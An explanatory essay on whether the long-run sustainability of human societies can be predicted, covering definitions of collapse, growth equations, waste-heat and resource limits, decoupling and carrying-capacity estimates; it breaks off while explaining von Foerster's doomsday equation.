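# Can the long-run sustainability of human societies be predicted?

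## Sustainability, collapse and what counts as a forecast

Human societies are sustainable in the long run if they can keep going, for centuries or longer, at something like their present population and standard of living. Ecologists, economists, physicists and historians have all offered answers on whether they can, and two of these answers are stated with considerable confidence. The Malthusian view is that population and consumption, which have grown for generations, must stop growing, perhaps in a crash, because the Earth is finite. It is named after Thomas Malthus, the English economist who argued in 1798 that population tends to outrun food. The rival view, which its critics call cornucopian after the horn of plenty, is that people will overcome future shortages as they have overcome past ones, by finding substitutes or better methods.

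In *The Limits to Sustainability Science*, the ecologist Mace (2012) comments on an exchange between macroecologists, who study ecology at large scales, and their critics. Mace grants that growth cannot go on forever in a finite world. Yet population and consumption have kept growing for decades, often at close to exponential rates. People may be using resources at the expense of future generations, resources may still be far from their limits, innovation may be compensating for scarcity, or we may already have passed some limits. Continued growth is consistent with all of these explanations, so it cannot settle the argument on its own.

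### Sustainable for whom, and for how long

Part of the disagreement is about what "sustainability" means. Mace notes that people often ask sustainability "of what, for whom, where, and over what time scales", and that the question has no easy answer. A practice that one group can keep up in one place usually affects other resources and other places. A city may run smoothly for a century on food, water and fuel from elsewhere, and whether that is sustainable depends on whether the places that supply it are counted as part of the system.

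The best-known definition comes from the 1987 report of a United Nations commission chaired by Gro Harlem Brundtland. The report called development sustainable if it "meets the needs of the present" and leaves future generations able to meet theirs. Johnston and Santillo (2011) count around 140 variants from the next two years and cite an estimate of about 300 definitions in all.

The Brundtland definition specifies whom sustainable development is for (people now and people later) and leaves the rest fairly open. The United Nations report that contains it, *Our Common Future*, describes sustainable development as a process of change and calls for incomes per head in developing countries to grow by at least 3 per cent a year. It allows the use of oil and minerals, although any use leaves less for later, as long as depletion is slow enough for acceptable substitutes to arrive before the resource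 runs out. Applying the definition to today's rate of oil use therefore requires a forecast of which substitutes will exist, and when.

Costanza and Patten (1995), in *Defining and predicting sustainability*, think sustainability is easy to define: a sustainable system is one that survives or persists. They argue that what usually passes for a definition is a prediction about which conditions will make a system persist. For example, the rule "keep the harvest below the rate of natural renewal" is a prediction that a fishery run this way will last, though it sounds like a definition of a sustainable fishery. Managers often know neither the renewal rate nor the true harvest very well, and they can only find out whether the prediction was right by waiting.

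Costanza and Patten also address how long a system must last to count as sustainable. Since nothing lasts forever, they require only that it last at least as long as its natural life expectancy, which is short for a cell, longer for an organism and longer still for a population. This test works well for a person, because we have records of a great many human lives, but much less well for a worldwide industrial economy, because there has been only one, it is young, and nobody knows its normal life span.

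It is therefore safer to define sustainability in advance, as the capacity of a specified system to last for a specified time at a specified population and level of welfare. Whether humanity is living unsustainably depends on these terms. Eight billion people might be unable to live at European incomes for a thousand years, even if four billion could live at Indian incomes for two hundred.

### Collapse, and some things that are not collapse

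In *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change*, Steel, Mintz-Woo and DesRoches (2023) define collapse as the decline of a variable below a threshold at which something stops working. A shrinking fishery, for example, has collapsed only when it can no longer provide anyone with a living. For a society, the variable is its material and organizational capacity to provide such things as food, housing and security. A society has not collapsed if its government fails to provide these things but a more competent one could. On their definition, the loss of capacity must also harm most of the population and be difficult to reverse. Steel and colleagues distinguish global collapse from widespread collapse that leaves some large societies standing, and both from the local collapse of a few vulnerable states.

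Scholars of past societies have looked mostly at institutions. The anthropologist Joseph Tainter defines collapse as a rapid loss of an established level of social, political or economic complexity. The geographer Jared Diamond's definition, which *The risk of climate ruin* cites alongside Tainter's, also counts a drastic fall in population alone. Institutions and population can decline together, as they did in the central Maya lowlands, where the population fell by nearly 90 per cent and stayed low for more than a thousand years. Because one can also decline without the other, *The human experience of social transformation*, a comparative study in archaeology, treats institutional breakdown and depopulation as separate variables. The physicist Tom Murphy, on the blog Do the Math, instead defines it by consumption, as a steep and probably disorderly fall in how much energy and material each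 person uses.

Most of these uses fit a broad definition of collapse as a large, rapid and lasting loss of population, production or social organization. "Rapid" can mean over decades, since historical civilizations seldom fell faster. Decline is slower or less severe. Transformation is harder to distinguish from collapse, because the same event can count as either depending on the size of the system being considered. *Why the Fermi paradox may not be well explained* makes this point about Angkor, the Khmer capital, which probably declined in the fifteenth century. The city's fall was a local collapse, but Thai kingdoms adopted its religion and architectural knowledge, so "reorganization" may better describe what happened to the region as a whole.

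Extinction is different from societal collapse, and *Climate Endgame*, a 2022 paper on catastrophic climate change, lists the two separately in its table of terms. The table also has a separate entry for "global catastrophic risk", the probability of losing a quarter of the world's people, along with severe disruption of critical systems such as food, within years or decades. Such a disaster would still leave more than six billion people alive.

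These definitions can conflict in a single case. Suppose the world's population halves over the next 200 years because people have fewer children, while health, income and education all improve. The population would shrink by about 0.35 per cent a year, which is not extreme. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) projects that the countries already past their peak, including Japan and Russia, will together lose 14 per cent of their people in thirty years. That is about 0.5 per cent a year, enough to halve a population in 140 years.

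This decline is a failure of sustainability if the standard is a constant population. It meets the Brundtland definition if the people of each generation can meet their needs. Steel and colleagues would have no reason to call it a collapse, since nobody has lost the capacity to feed or house people. Neither would Murphy, unless energy use per person plunged. Whether it fits Diamond's wording depends on whether a halving spread over eight generations is "drastic". The loss would pass the one-quarter threshold in *Climate Endgame* after about 83 years, but without a breakdown of food supplies or anything similar. Some people would welcome the decline. When the 2024 projections showed world population peaking earlier and at a lower level than previously projected, the UN's Li Junhua called it "a hopeful sign" (Deen 2024, *UN Projects World Population to Rise*).

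The time scale matters here too. If the same decline continued for 2,000 years, ten halvings would reduce eight billion people to about eight million, and it is hard to see how they could run anything like a modern economy. The first 200 years would look the same whether or not the decline later stopped.

### Two growth equations

Much of the argument about the long run relies on two short equations. If a population of size N grows in proportion to its size, then

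dN/dt = rN

where dN/dt is the number of people added per year and r is the growth rate, births minus deaths per head. This is exponential growth. The population doubles every (ln 2)/r years, or roughly 70 divided by the growth rate in per cent. A town of 1,000 people that grows at 2 per cent a year has 2,000 after 35 years and 4,000 after 70. After 350 years, which is ten doublings, it has about a million.

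Over spans like that, small differences in r produce very large differences in the result. Murphy writes that if growth of about 2 per cent a year continued, people would be mining materials at 10,000 times the present pace in 400 years. Exactly 2 per cent gives a factor of about 2,750, and reaching 10,000 takes 2.33 per cent. Both factors are absurdly high, so Murphy's point holds, but nobody knows the growth rate of anything over four centuries to within a third of a percentage point.

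The exponential equation has no ceiling. The logistic equation adds one:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

K is the carrying capacity, the population that an environment can support indefinitely under stated conditions. While N is small, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. As N approaches K, the bracket shrinks to zero and growth stops. If r is 2 per cent and K is 10,000, a population of 1,000 adds 18 people a year, one of 5,000 adds 50, and one of 9,000 adds 18. Without a ceiling, the population of 1,000 would add 20, so an observer at that stage would have trouble telling which equation applied.

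This population takes about 220 years to grow from 1,000 to 9,000. If r is 1 per cent, it takes 440 years, though K is the same in both cases.

### Bounds, projections, scenarios and forecasts

K in that example is a bound, a limit that a quantity cannot pass. (In the logistic equation, at least, a population that starts below K never passes it.) We cannot calculate the 220 years or the 440 from the bound alone. We also need a growth rate, and once we assume one we have a projection, a statement of what follows if certain assumptions hold. A projection can be calculated correctly and still not come true, because its assumptions may not hold. A scenario is a set of such assumptions that describes one way the future might go, usually with no probability attached. A forecast is a claim about what will happen, with or without a probability, and whoever makes it is responsible for the assumptions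 as well as the arithmetic.

Climate science depends heavily on these distinctions. Researchers project how the climate would respond to a scenario of future emissions, and the scenario includes assumptions about society and technology that may turn out false. Some scenarios can serve their purpose without coming true. In its glossary, the IPCC (2014), the UN body that assesses climate research, describes baseline scenarios as "counterfactual constructions" that show what emissions would be without further policy, so that people can compare policies. A baseline is therefore not a failed forecast if governments act and emissions are lower.

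People arguing about sustainability can easily confuse bounds, projections and forecasts. Murphy calculates that if energy use kept growing at about 2 per cent a year, waste heat alone would bring the Earth to boiling temperatures in 400 years. The calculation relies on a bound on how much heat the planet can shed while staying habitable. The 400 years is a projection, which Murphy does not expect to come true because growth has to end well before then. But Murphy also makes a forecast, that collapse is "the most likely outcome". This does not follow from the calculation, because growth could end by levelling off. Murphy has separate arguments against a levelling-off, such as the rate at which people are using up forests and minerals. Murphy's other reason, "assume the risk real, so that it may be prevented", may be a sensible rule for action but is not evidence about how likely collapse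 is.

Students of population were arguing over the distinction between projections and forecasts by the early 1960s. In April 1962 the physicist Heinz von Foerster, with Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published "'Projections' versus 'Forecasts' in Human Population Studies" in *Science*. Umpleby, in *Papers on World Population*, lists it among the sequels to their "doomsday" article of 1960. The subtitle of the 1960 article gave a date at which population would approach infinity "if it grows as it has grown" over the previous two thousand years. The date was conditional, but *Time* introduced von Foerster as "the latest to cry extinction of the human race".

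The demographer Keyfitz (1984), in *The Social and Political Context of Population Forecasting*, attributes such misreadings to the different needs of statistical agencies and their readers, rather than to carelessness. Nobody can describe the future before it occurs, so an agency protects itself by publishing the consequences of some assumptions and calling them projections. Its readers need a picture of the future to plan, so they use the numbers as forecasts. Keyfitz calls this a division of responsibility. Its weakness is that readers must judge which assumptions are likely, though they may know less about this than the agency does. Keyfitz adds that a reader who picks the projection with the most agreeable result might as well choose among random numbers.

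The UN's population figures now include both projections and a forecast. In the projections reported in *Global population growth is slowing* (Buchholz, 2026), world population peaks at around 10.3 billion in 2084 in the medium scenario, but starts to decline in the early 2060s if birth rates fall much further. The forecast, made in 2024, is an 80 per cent probability that world population will peak this century. Ten years earlier, the UN put that probability at about 30 per cent.

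A single outcome cannot show whether a forecaster was right to call an event 80 per cent likely, but a record of many forecasts can. Forecasters are well calibrated if the things they call 80 per cent likely happen about 80 per cent of the time, and overconfident if they are right less often than their stated certainty implies. Keyfitz (1981) thought it fair to judge demographers by this standard. They could not be blamed for failing to predict the population 20 years ahead, but they could be held responsible for warning the public how large their errors were likely to be.

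There is no long record of past global civilizations against which to check a forecast about the fate of ours. Forecasters therefore tend to argue from first principles, meaning general laws or regularities. Some of these come from physics, such as the conservation of energy and matter and the laws of thermodynamics. Others come from what ecologists know about how populations grow, press on their resources and die out. Forecasters also draw on history, citing the fall of earlier societies or, if they are optimists, the many inventions that overcame shortages. The physical laws are more reliable than the lessons from history. Nobody expects an exception to the conservation of energy, but the claims that complex societies always fall eventually, or that a substitute always turns up in time, are generalizations from past cases, and the next case may not fit.

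## Physical limits, and why a limit is not a date

In June 2012, the day before a United Nations conference on sustainable development opened in Rio de Janeiro, the journal *PLoS Biology* published an essay by eleven scientists who thought that research on sustainability had neglected physics. Burger, Allen and colleagues (2012), in *The Macroecology of Sustainability*, had searched the literature since 1980 and found 23,535 papers that mentioned sustainability. Nearly half also mentioned development or economics, 17 per cent mentioned ecology, and fewer than 1 per cent mentioned thermodynamics or a steady state. Their own argument runs roughly as follows:

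1. Human economies obey the conservation laws and thermodynamics. They need a continual supply of energy, and they can neither create matter nor destroy it.
2. Farms, cities and countries depend on larger systems for their supplies and for the disposal of their waste.
3. The largest of these systems, the Earth, is finite. Throughput, the flow of energy and materials that people take in and return as waste, therefore has a limit.
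4. Growth in throughput must end.
5. People have already reached or passed the limits for several essential resources.

The first four statements were as true in 1812 as in 2012. The last is about specific quantities in specific years, and nobody could deduce it from the others.

### A salmon run and a city

Burger and colleagues illustrate conservation of matter with the sockeye salmon fishery of Bristol Bay in Alaska, which people often cite as a success because the yearly runs have not declined. Between 2007 and 2009, commercial boats took about 70 per cent of the run, removing more than 83,000 tonnes of fish a year. Those fish contained about 12,000 tonnes of carbon, 2,500 of nitrogen and 330 of phosphorus, much of which would otherwise have ended up in the rivers, lakes and forests upstream. Bears and eagles get fewer fish, and the lakes get fewer nutrients. In one nutrient-poor lake,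 plant growth has fallen to about a third of its level before commercial fishing. Burger and colleagues conclude that the fishery is "probably not entirely sustainable".

The accounting is sound, since a salmon that people eat cannot also feed a bear. But the conclusion depends on what the fishery is supposed to sustain. If it is the catch, the record is good. The Wild Salmon Center's *Biocomplexity and Fisheries Sustainability Report* describes record catches over twenty years and attributes them to the several hundred spawning populations, some of which thrived when a change of climate hurt others. *Using Grizzly Bears to Assess Harvest-Ecosystem Tradeoffs in Salmon Fisheries* (Levi, Darimont and colleagues, 2012) treats the bears' share as a trade-off that managers can measure and then decide on. A harvest that leaves too little for bears may be a poor choice and still continue for centuries.

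The second case is Portland, Oregon, which called itself the most sustainable city in America. Each year the city and its surrounding county, with 715,000 people, took in at least 1.25 billion litres of gasoline (about 1,750 litres per resident), 136 billion litres of water and half a million tonnes of food, along with 28.8 billion megajoules of natural gas and 31.1 billion of electricity. They produced 99 billion litres of sewage and a million tonnes of solid waste. These flows were about average for an American city of that size, despite Portland's bicycle paths. Burger and colleagues suggest imagining a medieval siege, in which some farms would manage for months but people in an apartment building would soon run out of water and food.

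The siege shows that Portland depends on other places, but this doesn't mean Portland cannot last, because a city can keep importing food for as long as someone can keep growing it. It is harder to know whether its suppliers could also support every other city that wants to live the same way.

Matthews and Boltz (2012), in *The Shifting Boundaries of Sustainability Science*, one of two replies published with the essay, object to applying thermodynamics at every scale. They point out that ecosystems and economies are open systems, so physical laws may explain little about a particular town or forest. But Burger and colleagues had already called local systems open and based their second premise on that fact. The objection is stronger against a different idea, that thermodynamics means ordered systems must run down. An open system can stay ordered as long as energy flows through it, and the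 biosphere has done so for perhaps four billion years.

Energy flows into and out of the Earth, but almost no matter does. This supports the optimists, because phosphorus that washes into the sea still exists, and people could in principle collect it again if they had enough energy. How scarce a chemical element is depends largely on how thinly it is spread. A limit on energy is harder to get around, so energy is the best case for a firm bound.

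### How long can energy use keep growing?

The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026) puts world energy supply in 2025 at 600 exajoules (an exajoule is a billion billion joules), an average of 19 terawatts (trillion watts) over the year. The figure covers only commercially traded energy and leaves out the firewood that families gather for themselves, so 20 terawatts is a fair round number.

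*Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) gives the inputs for calculating how much sunlight the Earth absorbs. At the Earth's distance, a square metre facing the Sun receives about 1,360 watts. The average over the whole globe, including the night side, is a quarter of that, or 340 watts per square metre. The Earth reflects about 30 per cent of this and absorbs the remaining 238 watts. Over its surface of 510 trillion square metres, that comes to about 121,000 terawatts.

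If energy use grows by 2.3 per cent a year from 20 terawatts, it equals the absorbed sunlight after t years, where

20 × 1.023^t = 121,000

t = ln(121,000/20) / ln(1.023) ≈ 383 years

In Do the Math's *Galactic-Scale Energy* (2011), Tom Murphy used a growth rate of 2.3 per cent a year because it gives a tenfold increase each century and is lower than the 2.9 per cent that American energy use had averaged since 1650. World energy demand has grown at a similar rate, increasing sixfold in 75 years, or 2.4 per cent a year, according to the Energy Institute's figures.

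Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, which the planet must radiate into space. This waste heat hardly matters at present, at about 0.04 watts per square metre compared with 2.7 from the greenhouse gases people have added. But in Balbi and Lingam's simple model, the Earth's surface temperature rises with the fourth root of the total heat it must shed. If energy use grew by 2.3 per cent a year, and the atmosphere and the planet's reflectivity stayed fixed, the surface would warm by 6°C after about 275 years. They cite a modelling study in which a rapid rise of that size caused global biodiversity to collapse. The warming would reach 12°C, too hot for people across much of the world, after about 307 years, and the oceans would boil after about 409. The planet would therefore reach the habitable limit a century before energy use matched the sunlight reaching Earth.

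The obvious ways around this limit would not gain much time at this rate of growth. Only about a third of the world's energy supply now reaches people in useful forms such as heat, light and motion, according to the Energy Institute. Eliminating every loss would let useful energy triple with no increase in supply, but demand would triple in 48 years. Solar panels add much less heat than fuels do, since the ground would have absorbed most of that sunlight anyway. But all the sunlight that strikes the Earth, including the part it now reflects, is about 173,000 terawatts, and growing demand would exceed that after 399 years. A shade in space that blocked the Sun entirely would make room for 121,000 terawatts of waste heat, which people would be releasing by year 383. If people moved into space and their energy use kept growing at 2.3 per cent a year, Murphy calculated, they would need the whole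 output of the Sun in 1,350 years and that of a large galaxy in about 2,500.

Matthews and Boltz object that Burger and colleagues disregard shifts in energy sources. They cite Norway, which got over 98 per cent of its electricity from hydropower, and Brazil, where biofuels supplied about 20 per cent of transport fuel. Such shifts do very little to make endless growth possible, though they matter a great deal for the climate over the coming century.

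The bound is about as firm as anything in this subject, but the 383-year estimate is less certain. It depends only weakly on the starting point. If present energy use were twice as high, the date would come 30 years sooner. Murphy's 2011 calculation started from 12 terawatts, which was too low, and still gave about 400 years. The growth rate matters far more. At 2.9 per cent a year, energy use matches the sunlight in 305 years. At 1.4 per cent, the average of the past ten years, it takes 627 years. At 1 per cent it takes 875 years, and with no growth it never happens.

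An earlier version of the calculation shows how far such a date can move. In 1969 the Soviet climatologist Mikhail Budyko, whom Balbi and Lingam quote, wrote that at the present rate of growth, human heat would be comparable with the energy from the Sun in "less than two hundred years". Starting from the energy use of 1969, around 7 terawatts, that requires growth of about 5 per cent a year, which was realistic at the time. Budyko's estimate puts the date before 2170, while the same calculation with the past decade's growth rate gives about 2650. The physical limit is the same in both cases. The date moved because energy use began to grow more slowly, for reasons that had nothing to do with waste heat.

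Murphy's calculation does rule out endless growth in energy use. Even Noahpinion, an economics blog that set out to rebut Murphy, accepted that much.

### Have people already reached the limits?

Burger and colleagues thought several limits were much closer than the one set by waste heat. They plotted the world's use of eight resources from 1961 to 2008 and saw consistent increases in the total use of oil, copper, coal and perhaps fresh water, although oil use fell for a time after 1979. Total use of farmland, wild fish, wood and phosphate had peaked in the 1980s or 1990s and then declined. Use per person had fallen for everything except copper and coal. (Later in the essay they describe coal as following a "similar pattern" to the limiting resources, which is hard to reconcile with these results.) They argued that supplies had failed to keep pace with population, and that the present generation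 was already compromising the ability of later ones to meet their needs.

The measurements alone do not establish this. Use per person can fall because people cannot get more of something, because they have learned to do the same job with less, or because they have switched to something else. Mace makes this point in the other reply and allows that efficiency and replacement may explain some of the decline. Burger and colleagues answer that people become more efficient when a shrinking supply drives up the price. That is sometimes true, but telling which explanation applies requires other evidence, such as why the price rose and whether people went without.

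Oil is the easiest case to check because its history is well recorded. Before 1973, world oil use grew by 7.8 per cent a year. Then OPEC, the exporting countries' cartel, took over the setting of prices and imposed an embargo, and in 1979 the Iranian revolution disrupted supply again. By 1980 the real price was ten times its 1970 level. Governments set fuel-efficiency standards for cars, and power companies replaced oil with coal, gas and nuclear energy. Total consumption took ten years to return to its 1979 level, and because the population grew over that time, use per person fell by about 15 per cent. Politics caused the scarcity in those years while plenty of oil remained in the ground, so the fall in use per person was not a sign of depletion.

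Burger and colleagues themselves explain that the area of farmland has been roughly constant since 1990 because farmers get higher yields from each hectare, so less land per person did not mean less food.

What each series counts also matters. The farmland series includes permanent pasture. The fish series covers only wild catches, so it would show the same decline whether people were eating less fish or switching to farmed fish. The wood series adds up sawlogs and the planks that mills cut from them, so it can count the same tree twice. The fresh water series consists of five estimates at ten-year intervals, ending in 2000. These choices are reasonable for a rough picture, but they only weakly support a claim that humanity has passed its limits.

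Burger and colleagues wrote that their results agreed with analyses reporting "peak" oil, water and phosphate, meaning that world consumption had begun to fall or soon would. Oil consumption has instead grown from about 85 million barrels a day in 2008 to 103 million in 2025. Consumption per person is about 4.6 barrels a year, much the same as in 2008. Carbon Brief's *Six charts show how clean power was world’s largest source* (2026) reports all-time highs in 2025 for oil, coal, gas and every other source of energy. Oil producers kept up with demand that year, as output grew by 3.5 per cent and consumption by 1.3 per cent, according to BOFIT's *Weekly Review 28/2026* (2026), from the Bank of Finland. The closure of the Strait of Hormuz in February 2026 has since cut off exports from the Persian Gulf, but this shortage again has a political cause.

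Phosphate production did not decline either. The US Geological Survey estimates that mines produced about 160 million tonnes of phosphate rock in 2008 and more than 200 million a year by the early 2020s, so output grew faster than population. Industrial wood harvests have also exceeded their earlier peak.

The plateau in wild fish has held up much better. The marine catch has stayed near 80 million tonnes a year since the 1990s, probably because fishing fleets have reached a real limit. People still eat more fish than ever because fish farms have supplied the growth, so the limit on the wild catch did not limit how much fish people could eat, though farmed fish need feed. Total farmland has also stayed roughly flat, with somewhat more cropland and less pasture. That fits the 2012 trend but does not show that the world has run out of land. National reporting on fresh water is too patchy to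 show whether there is a plateau, and even a reliable world total would hide the places where wells are running dry.

Burger and colleagues' argument that resources depend on one another is stronger than their argument from trends. Reducing the strain on one resource can increase the strain on another. Farmers held the cultivated area constant by using more fertilizer, irrigation water and fuel, and miners get copper from poorer ores by using more energy. Phosphate has no substitute, since every living thing needs it. It is therefore unsafe to infer from a single chart either that a problem has been solved or that a limit has arrived.

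Mace also describes a problem with relying on prices as a warning. As a resource such as fish becomes scarce, its price rises, which can lead people to exploit what is left more heavily and make a complete collapse more likely. National accounts are little help here, because they record the fish brought to market but not the condition of the remaining stock.

Matthews and Boltz think that the supply of resources is less of a problem than the Earth's capacity to absorb waste, and they are probably right. People can keep adding waste after a sink is full, whereas a shortage of a resource forces them to use less of it. Carbon dioxide emissions from energy rose by another 1.1 per cent in 2025, long after the concentration in the atmosphere had begun to climb. The claim that people have already exceeded a limit is well supported here, at least if the limit is the amount that nature can absorb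 without the climate changing. But a society can exceed a limit of this kind for decades while its economy keeps growing, so we can infer little from this about when growth will stop.

Matthews and Boltz wrote the more optimistic of the two replies to Burger and colleagues. They call the essay's outlook "overly deterministic" and worry that readers will either reject it or despair. Readers' reactions may be a reason to write differently, but they have no bearing on whether the outlook is correct. Matthews and Boltz point out that similar predictions failed before, and that governments dealt with the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. They also mention the collapse of the Atlantic cod fishery and the failure of the 2009 climate talks in Copenhagen. From this mixed record they conclude that "we can credibly assume" that people will correct their course when survival requires it.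 No law of physics or society supports that assumption, or the claim that it is already too late.

### Can the economy grow without more throughput?

A limit on throughput is a limit on physical flows, measured in joules and tonnes. Gross domestic product (GDP) is the monetary value of what an economy produces in a year, and many economists expect it to keep growing after those flows stop growing. They call this decoupling. In relative decoupling, throughput grows more slowly than GDP, while in absolute decoupling it stays level or falls as GDP grows. Only absolute decoupling would let an economy keep growing under a fixed physical limit.

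In *Energetic Limits to Economic Growth* (2011), James Brown and colleagues, several of whom also signed the 2012 essay, compared energy use and GDP per person across some 220 countries. Energy use per person rose with GDP per person to the power of about 0.76. A country with twice the income per person typically used about 1.7 times as much energy per person, and one with ten times the income used nearly six times as much. An article on the website Resilience explains that mammals follow a similar rule. A rabbit ten times as heavy as a rat needs only five or six times the energy. But economies differ from animals, and a similar exponent could arise for quite different reasons.

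A comparison of rich and poor countries in the same years also may not describe how any of them will develop, and the history of the world economy suggests that it does not. Using data from 1950 to 2018, Jarvis and King (2020) found in *Energetic Regimes of the Global Economy* that energy use and world output grew in step until the oil shocks of the 1970s, after which output grew faster. The Energy Institute's figures show that over the past ten years GDP grew by 2.7 per cent a year and energy supply by 1.4 per cent. Population grew by about 1 per cent a year, so income per person rose by some 1.7 per cent a year and energy use per person by 0.4 per cent. With an exponent of 0.76, energy use per person would have risen by 1.3 per cent a year.

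The link between energy use and GDP has weakened considerably, but world energy use is still rising. To hold it constant while GDP grows at 2.7 per cent a year, energy use per unit of GDP would have to fall by 2.6 per cent every year. The largest annual fall since the series began in 1965 was 3.3 per cent, in 1980, during a crisis in which oil cost ten times its former price. Absolute decoupling worldwide would require a fall close to that record every year.

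Some regions have used less energy while their economies grew. The European Union, for example, used 11 per cent less in 2025 than in 2015. Part of this energy use may have moved abroad, as happens when a country closes its steelworks and imports steel instead. Portland's accounts would also look better if they left out everything made elsewhere. Over the same decade, energy supply in the Asia-Pacific region grew by 64 exajoules, about ten times the European Union's reduction.

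Another part comes from replacing fuels in power stations. A plant that burns coal or gas turns about 41 per cent of the heat into electricity, whereas the statistics count wind and solar power as fully efficient. Generating a unit of electricity from wind instead of coal therefore cuts the total by well over one unit. The saving is real, since less heat is released, but a country can make it only once.

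If decoupling allowed GDP to grow at 2.7 per cent a year for 400 years on a constant supply of energy, each joule would have to support about 42,000 times as much output as now. Many tasks can't become that much more efficient. Bringing a litre of water to the boil takes a certain amount of energy however efficient the kettle is, and human bodies run on about 120 watts each, so eight billion people need roughly a terawatt as food, not counting the energy used to cook it. Growth would have to come almost entirely from things like better software, medicine or music, while food and heating shrank to a tiny share of spending.

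That picture is puzzling, because if energy were the one thing nobody could increase, its owners should be able to charge a great deal for it, and its share of spending should not vanish. On the other hand, statisticians count improvements in quality as growth, and no physical law limits how much people will value a better medicine. The thermodynamic argument therefore shows that energy use has to stop growing, but it doesn't settle whether GDP does too.

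### Plateau, decline or crash

A limit on throughput does not determine how growth ends. Balbi and Lingam describe three outcomes consistent with their calculation. A technological species may grow until it makes its planet uninhabitable, it may slow or reverse its growth in time to avoid this, or it may move its energy use into space. They add that growth could also cause a collapse short of extinction, which would lower energy use and give the survivors more time.

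American energy use has more or less levelled off. After growing at 2.9 per cent a year for three and a half centuries, it rose by only 0.2 per cent a year between 2015 and 2025. The United States was far from a thermal limit, and no shortage forced the change. So growth can level off long before reaching a physical limit, at least in one rich country that can import from others.

*Two Murphys, Part 5* (2026) reprints a long exchange between Tom Murphy and Dave Murphy about whether the whole world could follow, and stay there. Dave Murphy, who advocates replacing fossil fuels, agrees that present practices cannot last and that the planet has limits. He expects population to level off as poverty falls, and hopes for an economy that no longer needs to produce more each year. Tom Murphy thinks that even a steady economy of anything like the present size would fail. Their moderator found it striking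 that they disagreed so deeply while sharing much the same understanding of the facts.

Tom Murphy bases his case for decline on ecological losses as well as the finiteness of the Earth. There were about 80 kilograms of wild land mammals per person in 1800 and there are 2.5 now, and he expects ecological losses on that scale to bring down modern society. The per-person figures exaggerate the fall because there are about eight times as many people as in 1800, but the total mass of wild land mammals has still dropped by roughly three quarters.

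Murphy's other reason is that a steady economy would keep using up minerals. Unlike sunlight, which people can use at a constant rate for as long as the Sun shines, minerals mined at a constant rate eventually run out, and after that a society depends on what it can recycle. How long the recycled supply lasts depends on how much is lost each time. If a society recovers 90 per cent of its copper whenever it scraps and remakes its machines, less than half is left after seven rounds, or 140 years if the machines last for twenty. If it recovers 99 per cent, losing half takes 69 rounds, or nearly 1,400 years.

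## Carrying capacity and population curves

Ecologists usually estimate how many deer a valley can support from how fast the herd grows at different sizes, rather than by measuring the grass. Bradshaw, Judge and colleagues (2026) explain this method and then apply it to people in *Earth has surpassed its sustainable human carrying capacity*. The ecologist calculates a growth rate per head from each pair of yearly counts and plots it against population size. If crowding slows growth, the points slope downwards, and the carrying capacity, K, is the population size at which a line through them reaches zero growth.

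Suppose the herd grows by 16 per cent in a year when it has 200 deer and by 8 per cent when it has 600. Every extra 100 deer take 2 percentage points off the growth rate, so growth stops at 1,000. The calculation works whether growth slows because the deer run short of grass or shelter, or because they spread more disease. But it assumes that they will keep living as they did during the ecologist's count.

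People change how they live, often within a lifetime. They have irrigated deserts and made fertilizer from nitrogen in the air. Bradshaw and colleagues list further complications. Some people use many times more resources than others. A population can exceed the number that renewable resources would support for a while by using stocks such as coal and oil. Carrying capacity also depends on the standard of living people will accept and how long it has to last.

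Birth rates may be the largest difference. Unlike deer, people often have one child or none even when they are well fed. Human population growth can therefore stop far below any limit the environment imposes, so the point where the ecologist's line reaches zero need not be such a limit.

The American biologist Raymond Pearl applied the logistic equation to human population growth in the 1920s. Lehman, Loberg and colleagues (2021), in *Ecology of the Anthropocene signals hope for consciously managing the planetary ecosystem*, recount that Pearl and others predicted a series of upper limits, and that the world's population passed each of them "without pause". Pearl had assumed that growth was already slowing, but the percentage growth rate was rising.

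In 1995 the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen published a model in which people raise their own ceiling:

dN/dt = aN(K − N)

dK/dt = c · dN/dt

Here a is a constant, and c is the number of extra people the Earth can support for each person added. If c is more than 1, the gap between K and N widens as the population grows, and growth per head accelerates. If c is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If c is less than 1, the gap closes and the population levels off. A record of accelerating growth is therefore compatible with a carrying capacity that exists at every moment but keeps changing. As Lehman and colleagues point out, when c is more than 1, growth slows only if the modeller imposes a limit from outside, so the model cannot predict when growth will slow.

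### Estimates from under a billion to hundreds of billions

Cohen also collected other people's estimates in *How Many People Can the Earth Support?*, and they ranged from under 1 billion to over 1,000 billion. One of the oldest is by the Dutch microscopist Antonie van Leeuwenhoek, who estimated in 1679 that the inhabited part of the Earth was 13,385 times the size of Holland. Holland had about a million people, so the Earth could hold 13.4 billion if the rest of its inhabited land could be as crowded as Holland.

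Jeroen van den Bergh and Piet Rietveld made a more systematic comparison in 2004, which by Bradshaw and colleagues' account covered 51 studies containing 94 estimates, with a median of 7.7 billion people. The lowest estimate, 650 million, assumes little technology and a shortage of water. The highest, 288 billion, assumes that every country has the best technology of the future. The median is close to the present population of about 8.3 billion, but because the estimates come from studies of different questions, this is not evidence about whether the present population is sustainable.

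A rough calculation for food alone shows why estimates of carrying capacity vary so widely. The world has about 1.5 billion hectares of cropland. If each hectare yields 4 tonnes of grain a year, at 3,500 kilocalories per kilogram, and each person needs 2,500 kilocalories a day, the land can feed 23 billion people who eat nothing but grain. If only a quarter of those calories reach people, because farmers feed grain to animals and some of it rots, it can feed under 6 billion. If the yield is also only 1 tonne, which was common before artificial fertilizer, it can feed 1.4 billion. If the yield is 10 tonnes and people eat all the grain, it can feed 58 billion. The highest and lowest of these estimates differ by a factor of 40 for the same area of land.

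Each of these figures is a valid projection from an assumed diet and yield, but the calculation cannot determine which diet and yield people will have. One might therefore look for the limit in the population record instead of calculating it from resources.

### The doomsday equation

In *Doomsday*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) found no limit to human population growth. They granted that in most species individuals compete, so growth per head falls as numbers rise. The resulting logistic curve fits fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in petri dishes reasonably well. But people, they argued, can communicate and form coalitions until they are, in game theory terms, a single player against nature. More people might then mean better protection from hazards and better living conditions, so growth per head would rise with numbers.

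They wrote growth per head as a₀N^(1/k), where N is the population and a₀ and k are constants fitted to the data. If k is 1, doubling the population doubles growth per head, so the next doubling takes half as long. If the first doubling takes 100 years, the later ones take 50, 25, 12.5 and so on. This infinite series adds up to 200 years, so the population would pass every finite number before then. This is called hyperbolic growth. In exponential growth, every doubling takes the same time.

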